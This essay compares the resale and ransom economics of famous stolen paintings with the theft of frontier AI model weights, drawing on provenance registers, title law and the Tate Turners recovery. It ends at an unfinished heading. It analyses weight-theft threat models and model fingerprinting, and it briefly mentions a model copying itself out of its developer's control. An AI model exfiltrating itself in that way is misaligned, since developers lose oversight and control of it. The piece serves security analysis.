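# Why famous stolen paintings are hard to resell or ransom, and whether the same would deter the theft of frontier AI model weights

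## The two kinds of theft compared

A stolen famous painting is very hard to turn into money because buyers who could pay a proper price recognise it and refuse it. Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues observe in *The Perfect Heist* (2015) that artwork is often so distinctive that a thief may find no buyer at all. This is called market exclusion, meaning that legitimate buyers, dealers and (in the case of software) hosting companies turn a good away because they can tell it is stolen.

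AI developers face a newer kind of theft. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, exist as files, and anyone who copies the right files has the model. Some of what makes a stolen Rembrandt a poor investment might also apply to such a file, since a company that openly sold access to a stolen model would run a real risk of discovery. But a thief can also copy a file without limit and use it out of sight, neither of which is possible with a Rembrandt. The two questions are therefore how far market exclusion discourages the theft of paintings and whether anything like it would discourage the theft of a frontier model.

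### What model weights are

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, using a huge body of data, and the model's abilities depend on their final values. The research organisation RAND (2024) describes the weights as combining all the expensive ingredients of a model, which are computing power, data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two of the leading models at the time.

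A rival who wants the same weights without stealing them has to assemble all those ingredients again. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves. RAND put the 2024 cost of running a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The files run to terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for the defender because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice.

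Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so the developer can keep serving customers as before. But it permanently loses sole control over who runs the model and on what terms. RAND cited the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and of one from the French company Mistral, which came to light in January 2024, though it treated only one of the two as a clear case of a leading model getting out for good. Some developers give up this control on purpose by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Once a model is open-weight in this way, as RAND says, there is no value in guarding any particular copy.

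Distillation differs from weight theft because it trains one model on another's answers, transferring ability without taking the original weights. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation matters to a study of weight theft mostly as an alternative to it, since a firm that can get much of a model's ability by asking it questions has less reason to pay a thief for the weights.

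### The thief's sum

A thief can sell a stolen thing, either to a final buyer or to a fence, someone who resells stolen goods. The thief can also ransom it to the owner, keep and use it, or trade it for something other than money. Such trades happen with art more often than one might expect. *The Science of Art Theft* (Clopés and Balcells, 2025) describes thieves who took a painting from a Galleria d'Arte Moderna, waited until the statute of limitations had run out, and then offered to reveal its location in return for lighter sentences for other crimes. After the robbery of the Green Vault, a treasury museum in Dresden, a defence lawyer proposed a similar exchange: the thieves would confess and return the goods, and Saxony would recommend less time in prison.

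Written out in words, the sum that a calculating thief would do is this:

*expected gain = (chance of sale × price) + (chance of ransom × payment) + value of own use − cost of the theft − (chance of punishment × its severity)*

In symbols:

**E = s·P + r·R + U − C − q·V**

Here s is the chance of finding a buyer and P is the price; r is the chance of getting a ransom and R is the payment; U is the value to the thief of using the stolen item; C is the cost of carrying out the theft; q is the chance of punishment and V is its severity. A trade for something other than money counts as a sale or a ransom, depending on who the other party is. For example, returning a painting in exchange for a shorter sentence is in effect collecting a ransom from the state.

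Market exclusion mainly affects the first term. It makes buyers scarce, which lowers s, and the few who remain pay little, which lowers P. Clopés and Balcells give an average black-market price of 7 to 10% of open-market value. If, for illustration, a thief has a one in five chance of finding a buyer for a painting worth $10 million, the first term is between $140,000 and $200,000. Exclusion also raises q for a thief who tries to sell, because each possible buyer could be an informer or a police officer. And if nobody else will pay, the owner becomes the obvious customer, which makes ransom look better by comparison. Exclusion barely changes U, the value of own use.

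The sum depends on the thief's beliefs, which can be badly wrong. Clopés and Balcells argue that art thieves are seldom experts in the art trade, may judge a painting by its legal price, and probably do not know that registers of stolen art exist. Such a thief would enter $10 million and near certainty in the first term, and exclusion cannot deter a thief who learns of it only after the theft.

The other warning is that the positive terms can all be added together for a file, but for a painting they are largely alternatives. A thief who sells a painting can no longer enjoy it or ransom it, so s and r together can never exceed one. With a file, the same thief can sell copies to several buyers, demand money from the developer and still run the model at home. P should fall as sales mount, though, because each extra copy makes the next one less exclusive.

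### Five differences between the goods

| Property | Famous painting | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One object | Any number of identical copies |
| Source of value | Display and acknowledged ownership | Running the model |
| Life of the value | Generations | Short, because newer models overtake it |
| Effect of return | Owner has the work back | Thief may still hold copies |
| Recognition | By eye | By a test of the files or the answers |

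Copying can also leave the victim unaware of the theft. A museum finds an empty frame and calls the police within hours, and every later effort to shut the thief out of the market depends on that call. A developer still has its files after someone copies them, so it may never learn of the theft, and buyers and hosting companies would then have no warning that the weights were stolen.

Stolen model weights keep far more of their value than a stolen painting when neither can be sold, because the weights can still be used in private. The owner of a great painting can show it, lend it, borrow against it and eventually sell it, but a thief who must keep it hidden can only look at it. A stolen model can answer questions and write software as well on a private cluster as on a public website.

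Stolen paintings, however, hold their value much longer than stolen weights. The Galleria d'Arte Moderna thieves could keep their painting for years and still have something to bargain with. CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported researchers' view that China's embrace of open-weight models was closing the capability gap with the United States. Where the gap is small, a potential buyer of stolen weights can wait and download a comparable model for free.

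An owner who pays a ransom and gets the painting back has recovered what was stolen, but a developer who pays for the return of model weights has only the thief's promise that no other copies were kept or shared, which it cannot verify.

Exclusion depends on the last property, recognition. A customs officer can recognize a Vermeer from a photograph, but somebody has to test an online service to tell whose model is behind it. In one test that Banerjee describes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, the developer trains the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then types the phrase into the suspect service. Such a test requires access to the model's files or to a place where it answers queries, and a thief who runs the model privately provides neither.

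### The main answers

One answer is that the market for stolen weights would be poor even without any special effort to close it. In a short list of possible motives, described as hastily written, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by offering a stolen model to the public. The developer has more hardware and lower costs, and if the stolen model was not yet on sale, it could release its own best model and undercut the thief. Banerjee guesses that selling the files to another government might bring $100 million or more, but there would probably be few customers, and the price would be lower if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. On this view, stolen weights are already hard to sell, as a famous painting is, and better ways of recognizing them would make them harder to sell.

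People who give the opposite answer cite U. The strongest motive on Banerjee's list is to steal a model that the developer still uses only in-house and use it for the thief's own AI research. If such a model made research five times as fast, a lagging country could catch up dramatically without ever offering the model to anyone. Banerjee also lists misuse with the safety measures removed, for instance in weapons development or mass surveillance. In cases like these, the theft would be worthwhile even if the first term were zero.

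If Clopés and Balcells are right that most art thieves learn too late that famous paintings are excluded from the market, then exclusion protects buyers and helps owners recover paintings, but it does little to prevent thefts. AI developers would then have little to copy from the art market. But the people able to steal frontier weights are likely to be better informed than the average museum burglar, so exclusion might deter them more, provided they wanted to sell the weights.

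The sum also describes some thieves badly. Banerjee mentions activists who would publish the weights out of conviction rather than seek a buyer, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Banerjee thinks governments would avoid publishing the weights, because their diplomatic relations would suffer if the world learned that they had stolen a frontier model from the United States. If so, recognition could still deter a government through the last term of the sum, by helping to identify the thief, even where it doesn't affect the price.

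### Earlier comparisons of this kind

Security researchers have drawn on ordinary crime before, also because the theft that worried them had hardly ever happened. From the 1970s, RAND studied conventional crimes as stand-ins for attacks on American nuclear sites. In *Attributes of Potential Criminal Adversaries of U.S. Nuclear Programs*, DeLeon, Jenkins and colleagues (1978) searched such cases for common features, such as the attackers' aims, planning skills and resources. *Major Crimes as Analogs to Potential Threats to Nuclear Facilities and Programs* (Reinstedt and Westbury, 1980, sometimes dated 1979) is the study closest to the present question. It covers 121 elaborate or high-value crimes, most of them known only from newspaper and journal articles.

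Reinstedt and Westbury found that thieves preferred loot they could spend. Cash and jewellery made up 78% of the cases and art only 13%, although art was valuable and museums had minimal security. They thought thieves were reluctant to steal things that need converting into cash, probably because a fence costs money and brings more people into the secret. For the same reason, they judged nuclear material an unlikely target for professional criminals, as they knew of no established fences for it. They added that this inference applied less to foreign agents. Most would-be thieves of model weights may well be foreign agents, so the need for a fence may do less to deter them.

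The 13% figure is weaker evidence of reluctance to steal art than it seems. It shows reluctance only if we would otherwise have expected more art thefts, and there are far more banks and armoured vans to rob than museums with masterpieces.

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on the security of nuclear materials, turned to heists in 2015 because attacks on such materials are, as its analyst Jarret Lafleur put it in *Sandia report draws lessons learned from 'perfect heists' for national security*, "extremely rare, which is good, but give us very little historical information". Lafleur and colleagues took 23 heists, mostly from published lists of the most notorious ones, and ranked the loot by how hard it is to sell, from cash (the easiest) through gold and diamonds to art. They also ranked the sites by how hard they are to break into. In most cases, loot that was hard to sell came from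 places that were easy to enter, while loot that was easy to sell came from places that were hard to enter. Lafleur and colleagues took this as a sign that thieves weigh one difficulty against the other. They may be right, but the pattern could as easily come from owners' habit of keeping cash in depots and paintings in museums.

Lafleur and colleagues also estimated a median return of $39,000 for each dollar the thieves spent. They counted loot at its full value, even when the thieves failed to carry it off. Thieves can't get full value for a stolen painting, because it is shut out of the legitimate market.

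Reinstedt and Westbury compared bank robbery with nuclear theft one component at a time, including planning, getting away, converting the loot and sending ransom messages. They did not claim that the two crimes are alike as a whole. This kind of comparison can reveal a mechanism and the conditions it needs, or a method nobody had considered, but it cannot show how often the new crime will occur. They asked readers to treat their results as inferences and not as "laws".

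The rate of insider involvement can differ greatly even between similar kinds of theft. In the RAND sample, crimes with a known or suspected insider only slightly outnumbered those without, while in the Sandia sample they outnumbered them six to one. Clopés and Balcells objected that neither sample included enough art thefts to draw many conclusions about museums, so they compiled their own sample of 40 museum heists and found that insiders were not the norm.

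## Why a famous stolen painting cannot be sold openly

A thief who wants anything near a famous painting's market price has to sell through a dealer or an auction house, because people who pay such prices buy there. *Governance under the shadow of the law* (Shortland and Shortland, 2019) puts the 2018 sales of the two biggest auction houses, Christie's and Sotheby's, at $13.4 billion, about a fifth of global art sales that year. So the chance of a sale, s in the thief's sum, depends largely on what happens when someone brings a stolen painting to such a firm.

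### An attempted sale

Before accepting any work, the auction house's specialists check whether it is genuine and whether the seller owns it. Its provenance (the documented history of who has owned it) should settle both questions. An old picture's papers are seldom complete, so a gap does not rule out a sale, and a thief can try to explain it with a false story. In Insurance Journal's *Why Art Thieves Are So Successful*, the art-risk adviser Jordan Arnold describes thieves who wait some years for the trail to go cold and then tell a gallery that they inherited the work. He advises buyers to ask for documents an honest owner would probably have, such as a sales receipt or the gallery's shipping records. For a famous painting, such a story makes little difference because the specialists already know which museum owns it.

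The next step is a search of the Art Loss Register, a private company's database of missing art. The company's staff check the provenance and look for a match. Shortland and Shortland put the database at about 500,000 items in 2019, when most national police databases held a few thousand. Gartstein, writing for the Center for Art Law, gives a later figure of over 700,000. Interpol, the international police organisation, has run its own database since 1995. It is smaller but contains only entries that police have certified, and anyone can now search it with a phone app.

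These searches make less difference for a famous Rembrandt than for the minor landscapes that make up most of the list. Everyone in the trade would recognize a painting whose theft had been on the news, but no specialist could recognize every painting ever taken from a country house. The registers made ordinary stolen paintings harder to sell openly, though not as hard as famous ones.

If the search produces a match, the auction house postpones the sale or quietly turns the work away, and leaves the seller to sort out the ownership. A stolen work that gets past the search can still be recognized before the sale, because curators, scholars, dealers and people looking for lost property read the catalogues and visit the exhibitions. The collector David Bakalar tried to sell a work by Egon Schiele at Sotheby's in New York, but Sotheby's withdrew it after an objection from the heirs of Franz Friedrich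 Grünbaum, a Viennese Jew who had owned it before he died in the Dachau concentration camp.

Reputable dealers alert the police when a possible theft turns up, according to Artsy's *Why Stealing Art Is a Terrible Idea* (2017), and officers can seize a stolen work that is on show or listed for auction. But the police rely heavily on such tips. London's Metropolitan Police had two detective constables in its art unit in 2018–19. An auction house may also decline a picture discreetly and hand it back, and a possessor who bought it in good faith can usually insist on its return. The checks are therefore better at blocking sales than at recovering paintings. Shortland and Shortland put the recovery rate for stolen art at 2 to 6%, though that covers everything from prints to porcelain and is a poor guide to the rate for masterpieces.

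### Why each party refuses

An auction house can lose far more from one bad sale than the commission it earns. The two big firms usually refund a buyer who later discovers a problem, even when their printed conditions would let them refuse. Sotheby's refunded $11.75 million over a suspected forgery of a Frans Hals. That case concerned authenticity, but a firm that sold a stolen work would face the same choice between a large refund and a public quarrel with a good customer.

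Dealers also face pressure from their own trade associations. Klerman and Shortland's *The Transformation of the Art Market* describes a German dealer who bought a Roman torso and only afterwards checked the Art Loss Register, where he learned that looters had taken it from a depot during the Lebanese civil war. He insisted that it was legally his, and Lebanon would probably never have sued over such a minor piece. But the register wrote to remind him of the code of conduct of his trade association, which he had helped to found and which could have expelled him. A day later he offered the torso to the Lebanese embassy for free.

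If thieves could sell stolen art freely, there would be more thefts and more insurance claims. Insurers therefore want it to be impossible anywhere to obtain good title to a stolen work, meaning ownership that holds against earlier owners.

Anthony Amore, the head of security at Boston's Gardner Museum, which lost 13 works to thieves in 1990, told Insurance Journal that nobody will "spend millions for a work they can never show anyone." Collectors buy great paintings partly so that other people will know they own them, and lending a painting to a museum raises both its price and the owner's prestige. Robert Wittman, a former undercover FBI agent, writes in The New Republic's *The Real Fate of the Stolen Monet, Picasso, and Matisse* that a painting's value rests on its authenticity, provenance and legal title. Theft removes the title and arguably the provenance.

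Criminals also have reason to refuse a famous stolen painting. As Wittman says, someone who deals in guns or drugs already has goods that turn into cash and would be foolish to swap them for something that doesn't. This makes the painting harder to sell than if only honest people refused it. Even buyers without scruples have to consider whether they could resell it, and it is worth little to them if they can't.

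### Who owns a stolen painting

In every legal system that matters to the art trade, a thief does not own what he has stolen. Lawyers call the underlying rule *nemo dat*, Latin for "no one gives", because nobody can pass on a better title than they have. In common-law places such as New York, a painting can therefore pass through any number of honest buyers and still belong to the person it was stolen from. Several civil-law countries, including France and Italy, give innocent buyers more protection. Klerman and Shortland list the time periods that apply.

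| Place | When a good-faith buyer is safe from the original owner |
|---|---|
| New York | Three years after the owner demands the work and the possessor refuses |
| New Jersey | Six years after the owner finds out, or with reasonable effort would have found out, where it is and who has it |
| France | After three years |
| Switzerland | After five years, under the general rule |
| Italy | Immediately on purchase |

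New York's time limit for claims is as short as France's, but it does not start until the owner has found the painting and asked for it back, so a possessor who keeps it hidden gains nothing by waiting. An owner who was unreasonably slow to search or to claim can still lose under a defence called laches. Switzerland tightened its rules on cultural property in 2005, and the owner of a work lost since then can have up to 30 years to claim it.

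Sellers can try to exploit these differences. Most European courts apply the law of the place where a work was when it changed hands, so a sale to an innocent buyer in Italy could in principle give the buyer good title permanently. American courts have become less willing to accept this. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Bakalar's case applied New York law to the Schiele, although it had passed through a Swiss gallery, because New York had an interest in not becoming a marketplace for stolen goods. Bakalar eventually kept the work because the court found that the family had waited too long. But Klerman and Shortland point out that the law can affect owners even if they don't expect to lose. Somebody who sees an even chance of losing a painting in New York will be reluctant to sell or exhibit it there.

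That is a serious handicap anywhere in the world. Of the 99 most expensive Picassos auctioned between 1988 and early 2021, 67 sold in New York and the other 32 in London, where the law protects original owners almost as well. A collector in Geneva who might later want to use those markets will pay less for a picture that cannot be sold there. Sellers at the top of the market favor these strict places because surviving a public sale in New York is good evidence that a painting is clean.

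Even a holder with a strong legal case may settle. Marilynn Alsdorf, a Chicago collector, owned a Picasso that the Nazis had taken from a Jewish family's keeping in Paris. She argued that a dealer had bought it in good faith in France in 1975, and she had some success fighting the heir's claim. But after FBI agents came to her apartment to seize the painting and newspapers covered the visit, she paid the heir $6.5 million to settle.

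The civil-law rules do little for a thief with a famous painting, because they protect only buyers in good faith, and the requirements for good faith have become stricter. Under the 1995 UNIDROIT convention on stolen cultural objects, courts judging a buyer's diligence must consider, among other things, the price paid and whether the buyer consulted "any reasonably accessible register of stolen cultural objects". Shortland and Shortland say that a sale can be in good faith only if the object has passed an Art Loss Register search, while Klerman and Shortland say only that a buyer who skipped the search finds it increasingly hard to plead good faith. The second view is probably closer to the law, since French courts presume good faith until the other side disproves it, and Klerman and Shortland treat a duty to search in Italy as only a possible reading of the rule there. Still, a search costs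 little compared with a valuable painting, so a buyer who skipped it will struggle to explain why. Even with a search, someone who buys a Vermeer soon after a notorious robbery will have trouble pleading ignorance.

### How the trade learned to check

In the 1980s hardly anyone checked where a painting had come from. Klerman and Shortland write that many insiders in the trade knew they were offering works of doubtful history, and that some may have suppressed what they knew. Thefts rose as art prices boomed, and insurers suspected that thieves were laundering pictures through a series of ordinary sales until nobody could trace their origin. Sotheby's in London was caught with looted antiquities several times that decade, and it returned them to the people who had brought them in without telling any government.

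In 1989 a former employee came forward with documents. Journalists investigated them, and in 1995 police raiding vaults at the Geneva Freeport, a customs-free warehouse, found thousands of illicit antiquities. When the scandal became public, the fine-art trade could say it had already reformed, because auction houses, dealers and insurers had helped set up the Art Loss Register in 1990 (Shortland and Shortland say 1991, and credit underwriters at Lloyd's of London). The register began by computerising a New York foundation's existing catalogue of stolen art.

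The register charges most theft victims to list a work and charges the art trade to search. If it finds a listed work, the owner owes it a fee, usually 5% of the work's value, or about 10% if it also negotiates the return. It earns more when more dealers search and more possessors settle, and it has campaigned for both by backing lawsuits and publicising its finds. Critics cited by Gartstein think that such work belongs with the police and that thieves can manipulate the system to get a clean certificate. The register replies that it could not fund the database any other way.

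Anyone who searches the register must give their identity, and the register tells the owner when somebody has looked for a missing work, so a thief cannot safely use it to find out whether a picture is listed. An open database offers no such protection. New York's Guggenheim Museum once defended its failure to report a stolen Chagall by arguing that publicity would have driven the painting further underground. That argument had some merit in the 1970s, when thieves could consult the lists too. Interpol's app brings back part of that problem but makes it easier for honest buyers to check.

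Pressure on the art trade to check for stolen works kept growing through the 1990s. Antiquities dealers formed an association in 1993 whose members promised to check their more valuable stock. Claims over art looted by the Nazis then obliged the big auction houses to set up departments to research ownership, and the register waived its listing fee for survivors and their heirs. Auction houses eventually checked even pictures that no one would go to court over. In 2017 an Austrian auction house checked a painting of deer by Friedrich Gauermann and found that the Nazis had confiscated it from a Viennese banker in 1938. Austrian law favoured the current owner, but the owner agreed at once to share the proceeds with the banker's heirs, and the painting sold for €18,500.

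The timing suggests that business interests did more than legislation to start the trade's routine searches. These began long before the New York decision on the Schiele in 2010 and before Congress extended the time for claiming Nazi-looted art in 2016. Klerman and Shortland suspect that the change in attitudes helped produce the court decision. The Art Loss Register's successes are probably better documented than the sales it missed, because Klerman and Shortland had access to its archive and Anja Shortland, who co-wrote both papers, has also written a book on its cases.

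### How large the discount is

The black-market discount is the gap between what a work would fetch openly and what a thief can get for it. Shortland and Shortland say thieves get 7 to 10% of the open-market price, the same range as Clopés and Balcells, but they cite only a 2012 article in the FBI's bulletin for police officers and offer no evidence of their own. Christopher Marinello, who recovers stolen art professionally, told Artsy that a thief gets 5 or 10%, if he finds a buyer at all. These figures are the impressions of experienced people, and nobody keeps a record of black-market sales to check them against.

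Individual cases look worse for the thief. In December 2000, robbers took a Rembrandt self-portrait and two Renoirs from the National Museum in Stockholm. The Rembrandt, worth about $35 million, sat in a closet for five years until the thieves offered it for $250,000 to Wittman, who was posing as a buyer. In 2001, thieves took 17 paintings worth more than $65 million from an aristocrat's apartment in Madrid. By Wittman's account, they tried for over a year to sell the paintings on the black market without finding a buyer.

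| Evidence | Open value | Thief's price | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI bulletin, via Shortland and Shortland | Stolen art in general | None given | 7–10% |
| Marinello, in Artsy | Stolen art in general | None given | 5–10% |
| Paul Hendry, a former thief, in Insurance Journal | $10 million, as an example | $100,000 | 1% |
| Stockholm Rembrandt | $35 million | $250,000 asked | 0.7% |
| Henri Martin painting from an English country house | About $150,000 | £1,000 paid | About 1% |

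The Stockholm price is only what the thieves asked of an undercover agent after five years without a sale. The deal was never completed, and a real criminal might have paid less or nothing. Somebody first offered the Henri Martin to Marinello for $20,000, and he went to the police. The dealer who eventually bought it for £1,000 thought it was a fake, so he paid the price of a decent copy.

Investigators also learn prices mostly from thieves who got caught or whose loot came to light, and a thief with a reliable private buyer would appear in neither group. The true average could therefore be higher than the cases suggest. For masterpieces, though, I would put more weight on the cases than on the 7 to 10% figure, which combines works that any shop would buy with works that nobody will buy. Amore rejects the 10% figure for masterpieces, since even a tenth of the price is millions. At the Stockholm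 rate, a one in five chance of selling a $10 million painting is worth about $14,000 to the thief, rather than the $140,000 or more calculated earlier.

### The collector with a secret gallery

A private collector who orders thefts and enjoys the results alone would avoid these problems, because such a person needs neither legal title nor a later buyer. The idea is popular partly because of *Dr. No*, the James Bond film in which a Goya recently stolen from London's National Gallery hangs in the villain's lair. People who investigate art theft mostly don't believe such collectors exist. Arnold says theft for a hidden collection is the rarest kind he sees. In Axios' *They stole $10 million worth of artwork*, published after thieves took a Renoir, a Cézanne and a Matisse from a small Italian museum in March 2026, Geoffrey Kelly, an original member of the FBI's art crime team, says there is not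 much evidence that such a collection exists.

Their testimony is weaker than it seems on one point, because police would never meet a successful secret collector, and most stolen art never comes back. The behavior of thieves who do surface is stronger evidence against the story. The Stockholm and Madrid gangs had taken the kind of art a rich recluse might order, and they were still looking for a buyer long afterwards. A criminal group in the south of France told Wittman about 75 stolen paintings in its warehouses, none of which it could sell. If such collectors were at all common, some of those pictures should have sold.

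Some thieves steal art for their own pleasure. Artsy mentions a burglar who took paintings he liked from a Paris museum. Such thieves seem to be rare, and one who keeps the paintings doesn't create a market for anyone else.

The Louvre robbery of October 2025 has revived the theory in a new form. *Suspects Shed Light on "Mastermind" Behind Louvre Heist* (Nayyar, 2026), drawing on *Le Monde*'s reading of the interview transcripts, reports that two of the suspects told investigators somebody had ordered the theft and taken part in it. One said he had been promised €15,000 to €20,000, the other about €5,000 more. *Inside the Louvre heist* (Euronews, 2026) reports that they were recruited only two or three days beforehand. Investigators are sceptical, and suspects have an obvious reason to describe themselves as hired hands. Even if the story is true, the man who ordered the theft does not sound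 like a collector. One suspect said the man complained that they could have taken more, as one would expect from somebody planning to sell the haul.

### What still sells

Most stolen art is easier to resell than a Rembrandt. Hendry says that 95% of art thefts are from private homes, that the items are normally worth $10,000 or less, and that they reappear at full market price after passing through a few middlemen. He gives the example of a Meissen porcelain figurine, which may exist in 500 or 1,000 versions, so nobody can tell which one is stolen. These figures are a former thief's estimates, but his explanation is plausible. Expert research can cost thousands of dollars and a lawsuit far more, so neither is worth paying for on a cheap picture. If the owner has not noticed the loss or never registers it, a search will find nothing. Even a stolen Norman Rockwell hung in an antiques dealer's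 home for years before he saw a news story about it. The FBI recovered it in 2017, 40 years after the theft.

Sellers can also avoid the places where people check a work's provenance. Freeports and private sales keep a work out of public view, online sales attract less scrutiny, and some countries do not share the newer attitudes to looted property. Prices are lower in these markets. Klerman and Shortland describe a split in which works with clean provenance sell at high prices in New York and those with doubtful provenance sell at a discount in places like Switzerland. The discount may be tolerable for a moderately valuable painting, but a world-famous one is also harder to sell because every private buyer will recognize it.

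Jewels are different again, because a thief can destroy the object and keep much of its material. The Louvre robbers took pieces of the French crown jewels that most reports value at about €88 million, or a little over $100 million. Nayyar counts seven pieces, while a report by the news agency AFP, published by Naharnet as *One year after Louvre heist, where are the missing jewels?* (2026), gives the number as eight. The difference may be Empress Eugénie's crown, which one of the robbers dropped on the way out.

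Those pieces would be as hard to sell whole as a stolen Rembrandt. But Tobias Kormind, who runs a large online diamond business, told AFP that getting recut stones back into the legitimate trade is "fairly straightforward", and that even the best laboratories would struggle to recognise most of them. Recutting wastes some of the stone and loses whatever value the jewels had from belonging to an empress. Cutting up a Rembrandt would destroy its value, because people recognise the painting by the same features that make it valuable. Whether stolen model weights are more like the painting or the diamond depends on how much a thief can change them without spoiling the model.

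Police arrested the four main suspects within ten days of the robbery. By its first anniversary, 19 October 2026, the four were in jail awaiting trial and the jewels were still missing. The last trace of the jewels is security-camera footage from an underground lock-up in Aubervilliers, the Paris suburb where the men lived. A team of 100 investigators has searched homes, cellars and attics without finding them. The Dutch art detective Arthur Brand still thinks one of the suspects may talk in return for a lighter sentence, and points out that police recovered jewels from the 2019 robbery in Dresden.

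## Ransoms, rewards and bargaining with stolen art

A thief who can't find a buyer for a famous painting can still approach its owner, who values it far more than anyone who would have to hide it. Suppose a painting is worth $10 million and another criminal would pay $100,000 for it, about the 1% that known cases suggest. Any ransom between those two figures leaves both sides better off than no deal. Economists call this a bilateral monopoly because the owner can get the painting only from the thief, who has no better buyer. The price therefore depends on who can wait longer and who bluffs better. Returning the painting, unlike returning a copied file, leaves the thief with nothing to bargain with.

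The price for returning a stolen painting tends to be about a tenth of its value. After thieves took 27 works appraised at $6 million from the Colnaghi Gallery in Manhattan in 1988, the gallery offered 10% of the value of whatever was recovered, according to Associated Press' *$600,000 Reward for Stolen Artwork Posted*. Shortland (2026) writes in *Selling stolen art is tricky, so why even bother?* that a finder would still be lucky to get more than 10% today, and would probably have to share the reward with the thieves and everyone who had held the work since.

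International Security Journal's *Stolen masterpieces* points out that if a stolen painting is insured, the insurer gains from any ransom smaller than the claim it would otherwise pay. Insurers also want the painting back undamaged. In King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware*, Shortland says this is why museums don't nail paintings to the wall, since a thief who tore the canvas getting it down would cost the insurer more than a negotiated return.

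### Why the exchange is hard to carry out

To collect a ransom, the thief has to contact someone who may be working with the police. Thieves who took a version of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* from Oslo's national art museum in the 1990s asked for $1 million. Nicita and Rizzolli report in *The Economics of Art Thefts* that the authorities never paid, but that opening negotiations helped them recover the painting and arrest the thieves. The Art Loss Register also passes leads to the police for such operations.

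Even if both sides want the deal, one has to hand over the painting or the money first, and no court will help a thief who gets cheated. The owner can be cheated too. The Art Newspaper's *Fakes of stolen Tate Turners surface* reports that while the Tate gallery in London was looking for two stolen Turners, two Germans offered a private detective in Antwerp a pair of pictures that turned out to be fakes. An owner therefore needs an expert to examine the painting before paying, and the holder needs some assurance that the expert has come without the police.

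This makes a trusted go-between valuable. The Dutch art detective Arthur Brand has spent 20 years as an intermediary between the police and people who may know where stolen works are, according to *Meet the Dutch art detective who tracks down stolen masterpieces* (Rosman, 2026). Lawyers can do the same job.

Museums also worry that paying for a stolen painting's return will encourage more thefts. The museum that pays gets its painting back, but the later thefts will mostly be from other museums. All museums would be safer if none of them paid, but each has a strong reason to pay when its own masterpiece is stolen.

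Refusing a thief's demands sometimes works. In 1961 Kempton Bunton, a retired bus driver, took Goya's portrait of the Duke of Wellington from London's National Gallery. He was angry that the government had spent so much to keep it in Britain, and he offered to return it for an amnesty and a £140,000 donation to pay for poor people's television licences. Nicita and Rizzolli say that he gave it back voluntarily in 1965. But Bunton never wanted the money for himself, so the case is a poor guide to how a gang would respond.

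### The Tate's two Turners

The theft and recovery of the Tate's two Turners are unusually well documented because the gallery later released its papers and Sandy Nairne, who led the recovery, wrote a book about it. The paintings, *Shade and Darkness* and *Light and Colour*, were on loan to the Schirn Kunsthalle in Frankfurt. On the night of 28 July 1994, thieves who had stayed in the building after closing took both, along with a Caspar David Friedrich landscape owned by a Hamburg museum.

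Britain's national museums do not insure their permanent collections, but the Turners were abroad and were insured for their full value. The insurers paid the Tate £24 million and offered $250,000 for information, less than 1% of what the paintings were worth, but nobody returned them for that amount. The Tate could not safely spend the payout because it would have to repay it if the paintings turned up.

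In 1998 the Tate bought back legal title to the paintings from the insurers for £8 million. Bailey (2000), in *Insurance deal for £24 million stolen Turners*, attributes the low price to doubts about recovery, fear of damage and the insurers' wish for immediate cash. If one ignores damage and delay, a price of a third of the insured value implies that both sides put the chance of recovery at about one in three. The invested payout had grown to £31 million by 1999, so the Tate still had £23 million after buying the title. It could now keep that money even if it found the paintings, so it had both the means and a strong reason to pay for their return.

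Police had caught three of the men involved, and a German court convicted them in 1999, but the men no longer had the paintings. The Art Newspaper reported that they had earlier tried to sell the paintings to an undercover agent. Nairne assumes that whoever ordered the theft had paid the three men and taken the paintings. He gave this account in an interview with Bailey (2011), *Sandy Nairne and his life as an undercover negotiator*, which is also the source for most of what follows.

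In July 1999 a Frankfurt lawyer, Edgar Liebrucks, offered to get both Turners back for 10 million Deutschmarks (about £3.2 million), roughly 10% of their market value. He said he was in direct contact with the people who had them. According to DW's *Frankfurt Lawyer Was Key to Artwork Recovery* (2005), the holders wanted a tenth of the money in advance as a sign of trust.

The Tate spent months getting permission for the payment. The Frankfurt prosecutor's office decided that it was in the public interest and gave immunity to Liebrucks, but not to the people he would pay. In Britain, the Metropolitan Police, the Attorney General and the Charity Commission were among those who approved it. On 28 April 2000, Sir Francis Ferris, a High Court judge, authorised the payment at a secret hearing.

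The two sides exchanged one painting at a time, so neither had to risk everything at once. On 19 July 2000, after arranging a payment of 5 million marks, Nairne received *Shade and Darkness* in Liebrucks's apartment. The Tate kept this secret because it feared losing the other painting. When a newspaper asked about rumours that November, the gallery's press office replied that there was no new information and that no discussions were under way, a statement Bailey calls "simply untrue".

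Negotiations over *Light and Colour* broke down five times before Liebrucks carried the painting into a Frankfurt hotel room in a blue cloth bag on 16 December 2002. He went to the bank for the money only after the Tate's conservator had laid the painting on hotel towels and confirmed that it was the original. A former Scotland Yard detective working for the Tate went with him.

| The Tate's account, from Bailey's figures | £ million |
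|---|---|
| Insurance payment, 1994 | +24.0 |
| Legal title bought back, 1998 | −8.0 |
| Payments through Liebrucks, 2000 and 2002 | −3.2 |
| Fees and expenses | −0.3 |
| Left over, before investment income | 12.5 |

Tate reckoned that by 2002, including investment income, it had gained about £23 million for its collection and had paintings worth about £35 million. The insurers lost £16 million. The people holding the Turners got at most about £3.2 million, about a tenth of what the paintings were worth, six to eight years after the theft. The Friedrich's holders first asked for €1.5 million, but in 2003 Liebrucks got it from them for €250,000.

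### Whether the Tate paid a ransom

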